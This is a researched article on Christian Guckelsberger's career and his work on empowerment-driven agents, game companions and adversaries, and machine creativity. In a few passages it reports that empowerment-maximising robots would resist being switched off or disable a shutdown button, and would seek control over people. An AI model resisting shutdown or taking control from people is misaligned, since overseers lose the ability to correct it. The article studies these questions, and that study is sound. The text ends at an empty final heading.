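# Christian Guckelsberger: Career and Research on Empowerment and Creative AI

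## Studies in Mainz and a first paper with Daniel Polani

Christian Guckelsberger is a German computer scientist and art historian who studies how machines could act and create from motives of their own. He is an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland. His main field is computational creativity, in which researchers build and study software that behaves in ways people would call creative. On his page at Queen Mary, University of London, he writes that he aims to use formal models of intrinsic motivation to make artificial systems that unbiased observers would find creative in their own right.

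Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, such as solving a crossword on the train, and not for a separate reward. In AI, the term covers rewards that an agent computes from what it senses and does, without a designer's score for a particular task. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues credit the psychologist Robert White with naming it in 1959, after he watched animals explore and play with no obvious reinforcement. They think it matters for creative machines because creative work seldom has a clear goal, and an agent that depends on outside goals has little to guide it when its surroundings change.

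Guckelsberger (2025), in *Academic CV*, gives these dates for his career:

| Years | Place and role |
|---|---|
| 2007–2014 | Johannes Gutenberg University, Mainz: BSc and Magister Artium |
| 2010–2011 | University of Glasgow: exchange year |
| 2011–2013 | SAP Research, Darmstadt: student researcher |
| 2014 | Darmstadt University of Technology: student research assistant, May to September |
| 2014–2020 | Goldsmiths and, from 2018, Queen Mary, University of London: doctorate |
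| 2020–2022 | Aalto University and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a national research programme: postdoctoral researcher |
| since 2022 | Aalto University: assistant professor |

### Mainz, Glasgow and Darmstadt

At Mainz he studied for a BSc in computer science and, at the same time, a Magister Artium in art history, computer science and business. The Magister Artium is an older German arts degree, roughly equivalent to a master's. A scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service paid for his year in Glasgow, where he studied computer science, arts and media informatics, and art history. In FCAI's 2021 profile, *Teaching creativity to computers*, he traces his interest in AI, and in whether computers could be creative autonomously, to that exchange, which he says "shaped my future career."

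Back in Germany, he worked for two and a half years as a student at the research arm of the software company SAP, designing and programming user interfaces for Infostrom, a project that the German research ministry funded across ten sites. He then spent a few months at the technical university in Darmstadt, where he advised on which statistical tests to use and built a tool for evaluating machine-learning experiments automatically.

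His Magister thesis combined the two halves of his education. He designed and tested algorithms that recommend works from art collections, and he wanted the recommendations to be both new to the user and unexpected. This is difficult because recommendations based on past taste tend to offer more of the same, while random ones are surprising but mostly things the user doesn't care for. Mainz gave the thesis a prize in 2014.

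Most intrinsically motivated systems in computational creativity at the time were also designed to seek novelty and surprise. Guckelsberger's BSc thesis instead examined a motive that does not involve seeking novelty. He wrote it in collaboration with the Adaptive Systems Research Group at the University of Hertfordshire in England, and it became his first journal article, *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014), co-authored with Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at Hertfordshire. The journal *Entropy* published it in June 2014, three months before Guckelsberger started his doctorate. Both men gave Hertfordshire as their address on the article, though Guckelsberger's CV lists neither a degree nor a job there. According to the article's contribution note, they developed the model and the mathematics together,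 Guckelsberger ran the experiments and wrote the text, and Polani commented on it. Christoph Salge, who worked with Polani at Hertfordshire, later became one of Guckelsberger's doctoral advisers.

### Empowerment

This motive is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced at Hertfordshire in 2005. To make a program prefer some situations to others, a designer normally writes a utility function, a formula that scores situations, and then has to write and tune another one for the next system or task. In *Empowerment*, the three looked for a single function that would work for all of them. They noticed that more sugar around a bacterium, a higher rank for a chimpanzee in its group and more money in a person's bank account all mean more options. Similarly, strategy in the board game Othello improved sharply once players understood that, other things being equal,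 it is better to have more moves available. They used this maxim as the title of a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

Simply counting the available actions won't do, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So Klyubin and his colleagues turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treated the agent as both sender and receiver. It sends by acting, it receives by sensing what happens later, and the world in between is the line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, in bits:

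E = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is its sensor reading afterwards. p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses each action. I(S; A) is the mutual information between S and A. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about the sensor reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is taken over every possible distribution p(a). E therefore measures how much the agent's actions could change what it later perceives, regardless of which actions it actually takes.

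Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, show that in a world without chance the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to step north, east, south or west, or stay still, and sense only its own position. In the open it can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. Against a wall one of the moves fails, which leaves four positions and 2 bits. In a corner two moves fail, which leaves three positions and 1.58 bits. A dead agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

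Randomness lowers empowerment. If a gale carried the agent to a random one of the five cells whatever it tried to do, its empowerment would be zero, because its choices would make no difference to where it ended up. Empowerment also doesn't include control that the agent can't perceive. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a pushable box in the middle, where the cells near the box have higher empowerment only if the agent's sensor registers where the box is.

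The result also depends on the lookahead, the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. With two steps, the agent in the open can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits) and the one in the corner 6 (2.58 bits). In a 10-by-10 maze from the 2005 work, a lookahead of five gave values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits (11 to 46 reachable cells), and the best-connected places scored highest. If the lookahead is so long that the agent can reach every cell from every other, all positions score the same and the agent has no reason to go anywhere.

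An agent that uses the measure as a drive picks actions that lead to states with higher empowerment. This counts as intrinsic motivation because the agent needs only a model of how its own actions affect its own sensors. Unlike artificial curiosity, the drive does not necessarily push an agent towards what it has yet to learn, so the agent may leave its world partly unexplored. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they maximised empowerment, but they concede that nobody has yet made a conclusive case for it. They also note that the drive will not take an agent to a goal set by someone else if that goal lies where options are few. They count a natural aversion to death as an advantage, since death means zero empowerment, though the 2014 study cast some doubt on that claim.

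### Three agents and one store of food

Most earlier work on empowerment dealt with a single agent. In a group, what one agent can bring about depends on what the others do, so it has to predict their actions before it can work out its own options. Guckelsberger and Polani asked how much the agent's assumptions about its peers affect its behaviour and its chances of survival.

Guckelsberger and Polani had psychology in mind as well as engineering. In a 1979 Berlin dissertation, Rainer Oesterreich had already suggested heading for situations in which different actions are likely to lead to different results, which is very nearly the same as maximising empowerment, but without the information theory. They also cited a recent experiment in which people doing a control task became frustrated when their empowerment was low and tended to work more efficiently when it was high.

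The simulation has only three agents, but the sociologist Georg Simmel had argued that a group of three already shows a wide range of complex behaviour. The agents take turns at a shared resource that never exceeds 12 units. Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead. On its turn, it either idles or consumes 2 units, which leaves it satisfied. A satisfied agent that idles, or finds too little left to consume, drops to being in need, and an agent in need that does the same dies. Every agent therefore has to consume at least every second round to survive. All three begin in need. An agent can sense its own condition and the level of the resource, but not the other agents.

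Before it acts, the agent predicts what its action would lead to if it were alone, then adjusts the forecast for what it expects its peers to do. Guckelsberger and Polani gave it one of two starting assumptions about those peers. Greedy peers consume at every turn, while parsimonious peers consume only as often as they must, which was modelled as an even chance of consuming or idling. When a forecast proves wrong, the agent shifts the relevant probabilities by 0.1, slowly enough that the starting assumption continues to have an effect. It then takes the action with the highest expected empowerment; the program does not reward it for eating or staying alive.

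The paper defines scarcity as 1 minus the ratio of the food supply to what three greedy agents would eat. Over eight rounds, they would eat 48 units. A full store of 12 that grows by one unit per turn supplies 36, so the scarcity is 0.25. Without growth, it is 0.75.

The agents followed three strategies. When resources were not scarce, agents that assumed greedy peers and looked more than one step ahead chose to consume. They preferred a low store because a nearly full one that refills quickly puts low levels out of reach, leaving fewer distinguishable futures. The authors called this risk-seeking, because an agent that underestimates its peers' consumption may find nothing left. At a scarcity of 0.25, agents that assumed greedy peers became risk-averse and preferred a high store, which now offered the most options because the peers would deplete it permanently. Agents that assumed parsimonious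 peers at the same scarcity followed a mixed strategy, consuming while the store was well filled and saving once it fell below a threshold. Agents with a longer lookahead began saving earlier.

Guckelsberger and Polani concluded that this is how one would expect rational individuals with purpose-built utility functions to behave. Their results mostly support this, but when food was not scarce and agents assumed their peers were parsimonious, agents facing a full store had no preference between eating and idling, even though there was enough for everyone to stay satisfied. An agent designed to stay satisfied would have eaten. These agents were instead driven to keep their options open, which can lead to different behaviour when food is plentiful.

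In the second experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani counted the surviving agents. They ran each combination of 27 scarcity levels, lookaheads from one to eight and both assumptions 50 times, for a total of 21,600 runs of eight rounds. Survival fell suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, because the store there starts with 2 units and gains one per turn. This leaves only 5 units in the first round for three agents that need 6 in total, so one must die however sensibly they behave. (The paper's formula gives a scarcity of 0.46 for those settings.)

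By the end of the runs, the two assumptions had made little difference to survival. Guckelsberger and Polani admitted that this seemed to refute what the first experiment had led them to expect, that assuming parsimonious peers would help when food is scarce. They then argued that living as long as possible is a more realistic goal than lasting the whole experiment, and looked again at the survivors after four rounds, where the difference was large. Above a scarcity of 0.47, agents that assumed parsimonious peers survived much more often, and at 0.75 all three could still be alive even with a lookahead of one. This makes sense because twelve units of food without growth make six meals, and two meals each will carry three agents through four rounds if they eat every other round. Agents that ate every round would run out of food in two rounds and be dead by the end of the fourth.

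The parsimonious assumption does help, but it delays death more than it prevents it. The benefit also appeared only after Guckelsberger and Polani changed their measure, and four rounds is about as long as careful eating can make that store last. On this evidence, I would not rely heavily on their more general finding that agents do best when they expect others to do what would be best for the group.

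Agents that assumed greedy peers and used a lookahead of one became indifferent between living and dying when scarcity was 0.75 and the store held fewer than 7 units. Such an agent predicts that if it eats now, its peers will empty the store and its next move will make no difference. That future has an empowerment of 0 bits, the same as death, so the agent has no preference between eating and starving. Guckelsberger and Polani call the resulting behaviour "suicidal". The aversion to death that Salge and colleagues attribute to empowerment therefore holds only while staying alive leaves the agent some choice. Assuming parsimonious peers reduced the danger, because the agent then predicted that its actions could still lead to different futures.

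Looking further ahead did not solve the problem. At the same scarcity, if an agent again assumed greedy peers, the most favourable state it could be in was worth 1 bit at a lookahead of four and nothing at a lookahead of six. With parsimonious peers, the figures were 1.81 and 0.64 bits. An agent that sees every path end in the same disaster has no grounds for preferring one, even if some paths are much longer than others. Guckelsberger and Polani called this helplessness, a term they borrowed from the psychologist Martin Seligman. They wrote of "appreciating the moment" and thought a shorter lookahead might sometimes serve an agent better. They suggested matching the lookahead to the time the agent can expect to survive.

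In their abstract they present the results as support for empowerment maximisation as a universal drive in groups of agents. This is a broad claim to base on three agents, thirteen levels of food and rules that the agents knew in advance. They called the model minimal and proposed, as the next step, agents that can perceive and affect one another directly, to allow the study of selfishness and altruism. Guckelsberger pursued a version of that idea in London with coupled empowerment maximisation, a rule by which an agent raises its own empowerment while raising or lowering another's.

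## The London doctorate and game characters driven by empowerment

Guckelsberger began his doctorate in September 2014 in the Computational Creativity Group at Goldsmiths, University of London. In 2018 he moved to the Game AI Research Group at Queen Mary, also part of the University of London, and received his doctorate there in 2020. He lists four supervisors: Simon Colton and Jeremy Gow of Queen Mary, Paul Cairns of the University of York, and Christoph Salge of the University of Hertfordshire and New York University. A British research council funded the doctorate through IGGI (Intelligent Games and Game Intelligence), a doctoral training centre for games research.

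For the first two years he also worked on the What-If Machine, a five-site European Commission project on techniques for computational imagination. He spent January to April 2018 with the game AI researcher Julian Togelius at New York University. From April to July he interned at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, working on intrinsically motivated agents that collaborate in Minecraft.

People often create for its own sake, but most creative software pursues goals that its designers set. In his thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), Guckelsberger argues that this reduces the software's actual and perceived creativity and autonomy, and that formal models of intrinsic motivation can help. He reviewed existing work, found that it used only a few kinds of motivation, and built two new models based on empowerment, which researchers had seldom tried.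 Coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM) governs how one agent treats another. Empowerment-based player experience prediction estimates how people will experience a game before anyone has played it.

### Coupled empowerment maximisation

Guckelsberger and colleagues introduced the CEM rule in 2016 while studying how creative partners challenge and support each other. They described an antagonistic partner as one who imposes constraints and a supportive partner as one who helps to overcome them. In a painting class, for example, a teacher may insist on one technique, while fellow students suggest brushes and materials to each other. A temporary constraint can benefit a learner by making them master the options that remain, but a permanent one amounts to sabotage. The researchers examined a group of robots that play tunes to one another, a marimba-playing robot and a drawing program called the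 Drawing Apprentice, none of which could deliberately challenge a partner.

They used empowerment to measure how constrained an agent is, so raising a partner's empowerment counts as support and lowering it counts as antagonism. An antagonistic Drawing Apprentice might allow its human partner only thick brushes, or show the canvas in greyscale so that they have to practise painting in shades of grey. These were predictions that the paper did not test experimentally. The first test came later that year, in a videogame.

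### The companion

Most computer-controlled companions in games follow hand-written rules and behave foolishly in situations their designers did not foresee. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) wanted a companion that could cope with any game. Its duties, in order of priority, were to ensure that the player could keep playing, to support the player's goals without getting in the way, and to protect itself so that it could continue to help.

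None of these duties appears in the program. On each turn, the companion works out a score for every action open to it and takes the action with the highest:

score = 0.5 × E[player's empowerment] + 0.3 × E[transfer empowerment] + 0.2 × E[companion's own empowerment]

Transfer empowerment measures how much the companion's actions could change what the player will perceive, so it rewards positions where the companion can be useful. E[ ] stands for an average over the player's possible next actions. The lookahead is two steps.

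Suppose that one enemy is about to shoot the player, a second threatens the companion, and the companion has time for one move. If it shoots the player's attacker, the second enemy kills it. If it flees, the player takes the hit. The weights in this table are the real ones, but the bits are invented for illustration:

| Player's health | Companion's move | Player (bits) | Transfer (bits) | Companion (bits) | Score |
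|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point left | Shoot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| One point left | Flee | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Several points | Shoot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Several points | Flee | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |

Shooting scores higher than fleeing when the hit would kill the player, because a dead player has no empowerment and perceives nothing the companion could influence. If the player would survive, fleeing scores higher because the player loses a little and the companion lives to help later.

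Guckelsberger and colleagues saw both outcomes in a simple dungeon game, in which characters can step, shoot or idle and enemies chase or shoot the nearest opponent. When the player was healthy, the companion first dodged its own attacker and let the player take a hit. It then killed the player's attacker before the next hits could be fatal, and dealt with its own pursuer last. When the player had one health point, the companion sacrificed itself.

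Other scenarios tested the terms of the rule separately. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room while the player walked away, because a narrow corridor leaves few directions to move in. It followed the player when transfer empowerment had a weight of at least 0.3. It also tended to stand diagonally to the player, where it was close but did not block the player's next step.

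Under the plain rule, a companion with a lookahead of two defended the player only when the player had a single health point left. In most games a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so an injury does not reduce empowerment until the character could die within the lookahead. The researchers therefore linked health to ability in the calculation, so that a character at half health is assumed to fail at half of its actions. The companion then protected the player from injury as well as death.

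In the second failure, the companion stayed out of the player's line of fire because it treated everything the player could do as equally likely, including shooting it. The correction, a form of trust, removes from the companion's forecast any player action that would probably cut the companion's empowerment to zero. Guckelsberger and his co-authors consider some form of this trust strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. The link between health and ability, however, is a shortcut that a long enough lookahead would make unnecessary.

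All the evidence comes from observing the companion's behaviour in scenarios the researchers designed. They put videos online, but nobody played alongside the companion. They chose the weights by experimenting and concede that the same weights might not work in another game. The health correction also makes the method somewhat less general, because somebody has to tell the companion which number in the game represents health.

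### The adversary

During his stay in New York, Guckelsberger worked on the opposite kind of character, an adversary. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gave the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5, the adversary's own empowerment 0.5 and transfer empowerment 0.1, and extended the lookahead to three steps. Its three experiments varied the adversary's surroundings and abilities without changing the rule. The paper won the best paper award at the 2018 IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games.

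In the first, a wall with a gap at each end divided an arena in two. An adversary that could shoot stayed in its own half, away from the cramped gaps, and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. Guckelsberger and colleagues called this adversary an opportunist. When they changed the player's weight to −1 and the adversary's own to 0.1 (one figure caption gives 0), it became a "daredevil" that left its half to hunt the player down. When they armed the player as well, the adversary dodged and kept its distance.

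The second experiment took place on a platform surrounded by lava, which removed one health point per turn. An adversary that could only move crowded the player and blocked their way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and then blocked every route back. When the researchers also let it heal the player, it still pushed them in, but healed them when they were nearly dead, leaving them alive with too little health to reach the platform.

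The researchers compared this behaviour to that of a super-villain. It follows from the formula, because the adversary has more empowerment when there is a living player it can still affect, while a player stuck in lava has very little empowerment left. When the researchers lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

Two more variations concerned self-preservation. In the first, an adversary that could fly and shoot escaped over the lava from a player who could only fight at close range, and came back to attack once the player had turned away. In the second, the researchers put a recharging tile in the middle of the platform, and an adversary close to death moved onto it, pushing the player off if necessary.

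In the third experiment, the player had to pass three turrets, while the adversary stood in another part of the map beside the tiles that fire them. The adversary stepped on the right tiles at the right times, and waited between them while the player moved from one turret's range to the next. As the player approached an opening between the two areas, the adversary left the tiles and attacked directly. When it had only one health point, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance.

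This is better evidence of adaptability than the companion study offers, because one rule produced behaviour that used pushing, healing, flying and turrets, though nobody had written instructions for them. But the adversary's calculations treat the player's actions as random, so a player is considered no less likely to walk into lava than to avoid it, and the computation required grows exponentially. The researchers themselves judged what was surprising, and they left it to a later study to test whether players would find such an opponent believable or enjoyable.

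The game characters also featured in INTERCOGAM, an EU-funded project on which Salge was a researcher. In *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, an article from the EU's research-results service CORDIS, Salge says that after a rule change the companion "would adapt to the new rules and produce sensible behaviour". Researchers on the project also tried intrinsic motivation on robots, and people who met the more curious ones saw their behaviour as warm and friendly. According to the article, an antagonist would be dangerous as a real robot. Project partners were also looking into uses for the methods at modl.ai, a Danish company that makes AI for games.

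### Predicting how a level will feel

Between the two character studies, Guckelsberger used empowerment to evaluate game levels. Developers increasingly generate levels with software, and they can't ask people to try every one. In *Predicting Player Experience without the Player*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2017) proposed having a program play each level instead and using its average empowerment across the situations it encounters to predict the human experience.

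They built a game called RoboRunner, in which a robot drives to the right at constant speed and the player presses a single button to make it jump over gaps. They generated levels with a chosen average empowerment using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate levels and keeps the best. The low-empowerment levels averaged 0.65 bits, the practice levels 0.75 and the high-empowerment levels 0.85. Levels below 0.65 bits were almost unplayable, and those above 0.95 had hardly any gaps.

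Eight people took part, most of them master's and doctoral students in games. On average, the participants played games for about 16 hours a month. Each played a practice level and then one low and one high level, with up to five attempts at each, while thinking aloud. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the levels differed, whether they felt different and which was more enjoyable. They then sorted the comments into themes.

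The players consistently found the low-empowerment levels harder, and most preferred them. Almost all felt passive on the high-empowerment levels, which had long stretches of safe ground. More than half had to concentrate harder on the low-empowerment levels. Some spoke of "flow", and some became angry or tense after failing repeatedly at the same spot. The paper received an honourable mention at the CHI Play conference.

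Guckelsberger and colleagues called the study exploratory, as it involved only eight experienced players and one game. A simpler measure might have worked as well, because the robot can jump only from the ground. It therefore has 1 bit of empowerment on the ground and none in the air, so a low average mostly means short platforms and many gaps. The promised advantage of empowerment is that the same calculation would work for any game, which the researchers couldn't show with only one.

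The players' preference also conflicts with the companion's aim of raising the player's empowerment, since most of these players had more fun with less. Vivek Myers and colleagues, who developed an assistant that empowers its user, discuss a similar conflict in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They think the main risk may be that empowerment works against what the person wants, because pursuing one goal can mean giving up the ability to pursue others.

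### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

That conflict matters more outside games. In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, with earlier laws taking precedence. A real robot would have trouble interpreting "harm", a word that human lawyers also argue about. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot raise three quantities instead of following these laws. Guckelsberger did not co-write the paper, and its core idea comes from a 2014 workshop contribution by Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani.

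| Asimov's law | What the robot raises | Closest duty of the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people | The person's empowerment | Keep the player in the game |
| Obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Support the player |
| Protect itself | Its own empowerment | Protect itself |

In the middle row, the companion raises its own influence on what the player perceives, while the robot raises the person's influence on what the robot perceives. Either will keep the machine close to the person. But Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared thing is limited, so a robot that seeks influence over a person has a reason to take control away from them. If the robot instead raises the person's influence on what it perceives, it gains by responding reliably, and the person can learn which gestures produce which response.

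Salge and Polani cite the companion paper, discuss its trust correction and reprint two of its figures, though the captions credit another 2016 paper by Guckelsberger and Salge. They also thank Guckelsberger for discussions. Their own evidence comes from small simulations. In one, a laser blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam.

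Salge and Polani do not claim to have a complete ethics for robots. A robot with a short lookahead might stop a bullet, but it would miss harm that builds up slowly. It is also unclear how to combine the three aims. If the person's empowerment always came first, the robot would never pursue the other two, and a weighted sum needs weights that nobody knows how to justify. They suspect that a robot with a long enough lookahead would need only the first aim, because a robot that is broken or unresponsive can't help anyone later.

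A serious objection is that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that serves one user on a small grid shared with a bystander. They trained it to raise a variant of the user's empowerment, based on what the user tends to do. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. In one layout it stayed on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that instead inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts, so the problem is not unique to assistants trained to raise empowerment.

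One response is to have the assistant raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done damage, the bystander gained in 52 per cent of them, with no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and replace the measure. They object that Salge and Polani's version ignores people's goals, their mistakes and situations involving several people. Their own measure considers every goal a person might have and estimates how likely the person is to achieve it, allowing for mistakes. It then combines the results across people, giving the most weight to losses by the least powerful. So far they have analysed only simple cases, using mathematics. In one case, a robot whose only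 objective is human power still disables the button that would destroy it under most settings, because losing the robot permanently would weaken the person who relies on it. It usually leaves the pause button working.

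## Whether a machine can have its own reasons to create

The companion, the adversary and the robots in the previous section raise empowerment because a researcher programmed them to. In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) asked what it would take for a machine to create for its own reasons. They looked for the answer in how living things keep themselves alive.

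### Questioning The Painting Fool

They imagined people interrogating a creative program about its work, with the program having to answer truthfully. Their example was The Painting Fool, which Colton had been developing for more than a decade in the hope that people would one day take it seriously as an artist. At an exhibition called *You Can't Know my Mind*, it painted portraits and added a commentary on how it had made each one.

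Suppose a visitor asks why a portrait looks the way it does. The program can reply that it had been reading a newspaper article, which set a simulated mood that guided its choices. If the visitor asks why it was reading the newspaper, it has to reply that its programmer told it to, in order to give it an interesting backstory and make it appear more creative. The visitor learns that somebody wanted the program to look creative, but not why it was being creative.

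Michael Cook and Colton had tried to improve on this with software that invents its own preferences, such as for certain colours, and sticks to them. Such a program could justify a portrait by its own taste, but if the visitor asks where that taste came from, the answers again lead back to the programmer.

Guckelsberger and colleagues expected most people to judge the program by its pictures without asking so many questions. But they thought anyone who did ask, and then refused to call the program creative, would have a valid reason. In 1843 Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". They took "pretensions" to mean motivations, and concluded that a machine creative in its own right would need goals of its own.

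### Symbols, bodies and curiosity

They thought a more elaborate program of the same kind would not help. They relied on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding a word. If manipulating symbols never gives them meaning for the system, no goal can mean anything to it either. Philosophers have disputed Searle's argument since he published it in 1980, and the paper does not defend it. The simpler objection, that The Painting Fool's goals came from Colton, holds even if Searle's argument fails.

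A robot's body lets it sense the effects of its actions and helps it keep track of changes around it, but doesn't give it a way to judge which changes matter. Shimon, the marimba-playing robot, treats music as a series of movements its body can make. But its designers fixed its goals too, and it stops working properly when the pianist it accompanies departs from the expected routine.

Curiosity comes closer to giving a machine its own reasons to create. In Curious Whispers, the group of robots that play tunes to one another, each robot prefers tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, and composes its own if it hears nothing interesting enough. This preference counts as intrinsic motivation because the robot works it out from its own experience. But Guckelsberger and colleagues asked why such a robot should look for anything new instead of hiding in a dark room. Its continued existence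 doesn't depend on the tunes, and a designer who makes it curious is assuming that it should behave like a person.

### Two conditions taken from living things

For goals that do belong to an agent, they turned to enactive AI, a framework that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke published in 2009. A stone goes on existing without doing anything. An animal has to keep finding food, or it will cease to exist, so food matters to the animal whatever anyone else wants from it. Froese and Ziemke held that an artificial agent needs the same kind of stake in the world, and set two conditions:

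- **Constitutive autonomy.** The agent has to generate its own identity, as a living cell does when it builds and repairs the membrane that holds it together.
- **Adaptivity.** The agent has to regulate its dealings with the world according to how close it is to falling apart. It must notice when it is drifting towards that limit and turn back in time.

Guckelsberger and colleagues argued that any agent that meets both conditions is necessarily creative, because people usually call something creative if it is new and valuable. Whatever helps the agent stay in existence is valuable to it. Novelty comes from living in a changing world, which will eventually disturb the agent in a way it has no response to. The agent can't carry a response to everything, because a more complicated agent needs more energy and material, which makes survival harder. It therefore has to come up with new responses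 that keep it going, which they call adaptive creativity. They credit a self-maintaining system that is never disturbed with only very minimal creativity, since it could repeat one cycle forever.

Every living being is creative by this standard, but the standard is lower than it looks. A response counts as novel if the agent reacts to a familiar disturbance in a new way, or if it reacts to a disturbance it has never met before. A woodlouse that curls up when an unfamiliar object touches it would qualify, even if it has curled up the same way all its life. An agent might survive on a few all-purpose reactions like this, and few people would call it creative.

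### Empowerment as the missing value function

To protect its own existence, an agent needs a way to work out which situations are good for it. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) proposed using empowerment for this, which measures how much an agent's actions could change what it later perceives.

To stay in existence, an agent must obtain energy and materials, which requires affecting its surroundings and sensing the result. At zero bits of empowerment, it can no longer do anything to save itself, so Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero as the boundary of death. They prefer this to a measure such as battery charge because switching off a robot reduces its empowerment to zero even when its battery is full. They point out that the robot would therefore try to prevent people from switching it off.

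Empowerment also falls before a disaster happens, as adaptivity requires. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. The agent is either on the bridge or lost, with no stage of injury in between. But near the edge, a gust is more likely to leave it unable to act, so it has a reason to keep to the middle.

The 2017 paper credits the 2016 paper with showing by simulation that empowerment-driven agents are adaptive, but the 2016 paper contains no simulations of its own. In it, Guckelsberger and Salge drew on earlier work, including experiments in which Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to evolve an agent's sensors and actuators. They also cited Guckelsberger's 2014 study with Polani as evidence that empowerment-driven agents can keep themselves alive under serious shortages.

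That is a generous reading of the 2014 results, since many of the agents died, and some that forecast zero empowerment became indifferent to starving even though they could still have eaten. An agent's estimate of its own empowerment can evidently reach zero while it can still prolong its life, which weakens the case for treating zero empowerment as death.

Guckelsberger and Salge also acknowledged that maximising empowerment can help to maintain a precarious existence but does not create one. They had assumed a boundary between the agent and the world, they noted, whereas a cell makes its own. Froese and Ziemke had already pointed out that nobody could test for such a boundary outside biology.

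### Whose rule, and what kind of value

If The Painting Fool maximised empowerment and a visitor asked why it kept its options open, it could reply that it would otherwise lose the ability to look after itself. If the visitor then asked why that mattered, it would have to mention its programmer again. Guckelsberger and Salge conceded that a rule installed by a designer does not truly emerge from the agent. They called empowerment "sufficiently intrinsic" because it depends only on the agent's own actions and sensors and works for any kind of body. But much the same is true of curiosity, which the 2017 paper rejects, so the difference has to lie in empowerment's connection with survival.

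That connection matters to some extent. Animals did not choose their drive to survive, so a goal can presumably belong to an agent even if something else put it there. But an animal without that drive would soon die, whereas The Painting Fool would remain unharmed on Colton's computer with or without an empowerment rule. For a program like that, the empowerment rule is no more its own than any other rule. The rule might become a machine's own if the machine had to work to stay in existence, and the 2017 paper describes building such a machine as an unsolved engineering challenge. Guckelsberger and Salge also outlined a stricter approach, in which the designer shapes only the environment and lets the drive emerge.

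Even in such a machine, empowerment would be an indirect guide to survival. Salge and colleagues describe it in their survey as a proxy for being prepared, and they hypothesize that being prepared is a proxy for evolutionary fitness.

The underlying theory has also been criticised. *Living systems* criticises the enactivist theories that give self-production a central place, and cites as an example Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2005 paper, from which Guckelsberger and colleagues took their definition of adaptivity. Froese still favours the enactive approach, but *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) acknowledges that it has so far proved difficult to engineer agents that are sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. Guckelsberger and colleagues had themselves allowed that the two conditions might be necessary but not sufficient.

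Survival is also an odd measure of creative value, because writing a sonnet seldom helps the poet stay alive. The 2017 paper deliberately bases value on usefulness to the agent and sets aside beauty and interest as ambiguous. In *From Product to Producer* (Pennanen, Linkola et al., 2025), an experiment Guckelsberger supervised on drawing robots, most interviewees associated creativity with personal expression, such as choosing what to emphasise or leave out.

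Guckelsberger and colleagues hoped to close this gap by starting with minimal agents. They hypothesized that an agent that kept improving its position, and not only in emergencies, might begin to alter its body or surroundings, or to rely on others, and that more complex creativity might grow out of that. They left the distance between these agents and human artists to later research. The theory gives a more convincing account of how a machine could have reasons to act than of why it would paint a portrait.

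### Embodiment distance

If value depends on what an agent needs to survive, it depends on the agent's body. People judge art with human senses and needs, so they may misjudge what a very different being makes, or see no value in it. Guckelsberger and colleagues called this difference the embodiment distance. They also took seriously the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim that human-like thinking requires a human-like body. If he is right, human-like creativity would be very hard to build.

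The idea is plausible but hard to test, because an observer who sees no creativity in a machine may be right, or may be too unlike the machine to recognize its creativity. The authors recommended judging from the machine's own perspective, but left open whether people can do that, or whether it would be enough to inspect how an artificial agent evaluates its surroundings. The idea also complicates Guckelsberger's stated aim of making systems that unbiased observers would find creative, since even unbiased observers have human bodies.

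### Art about being a machine

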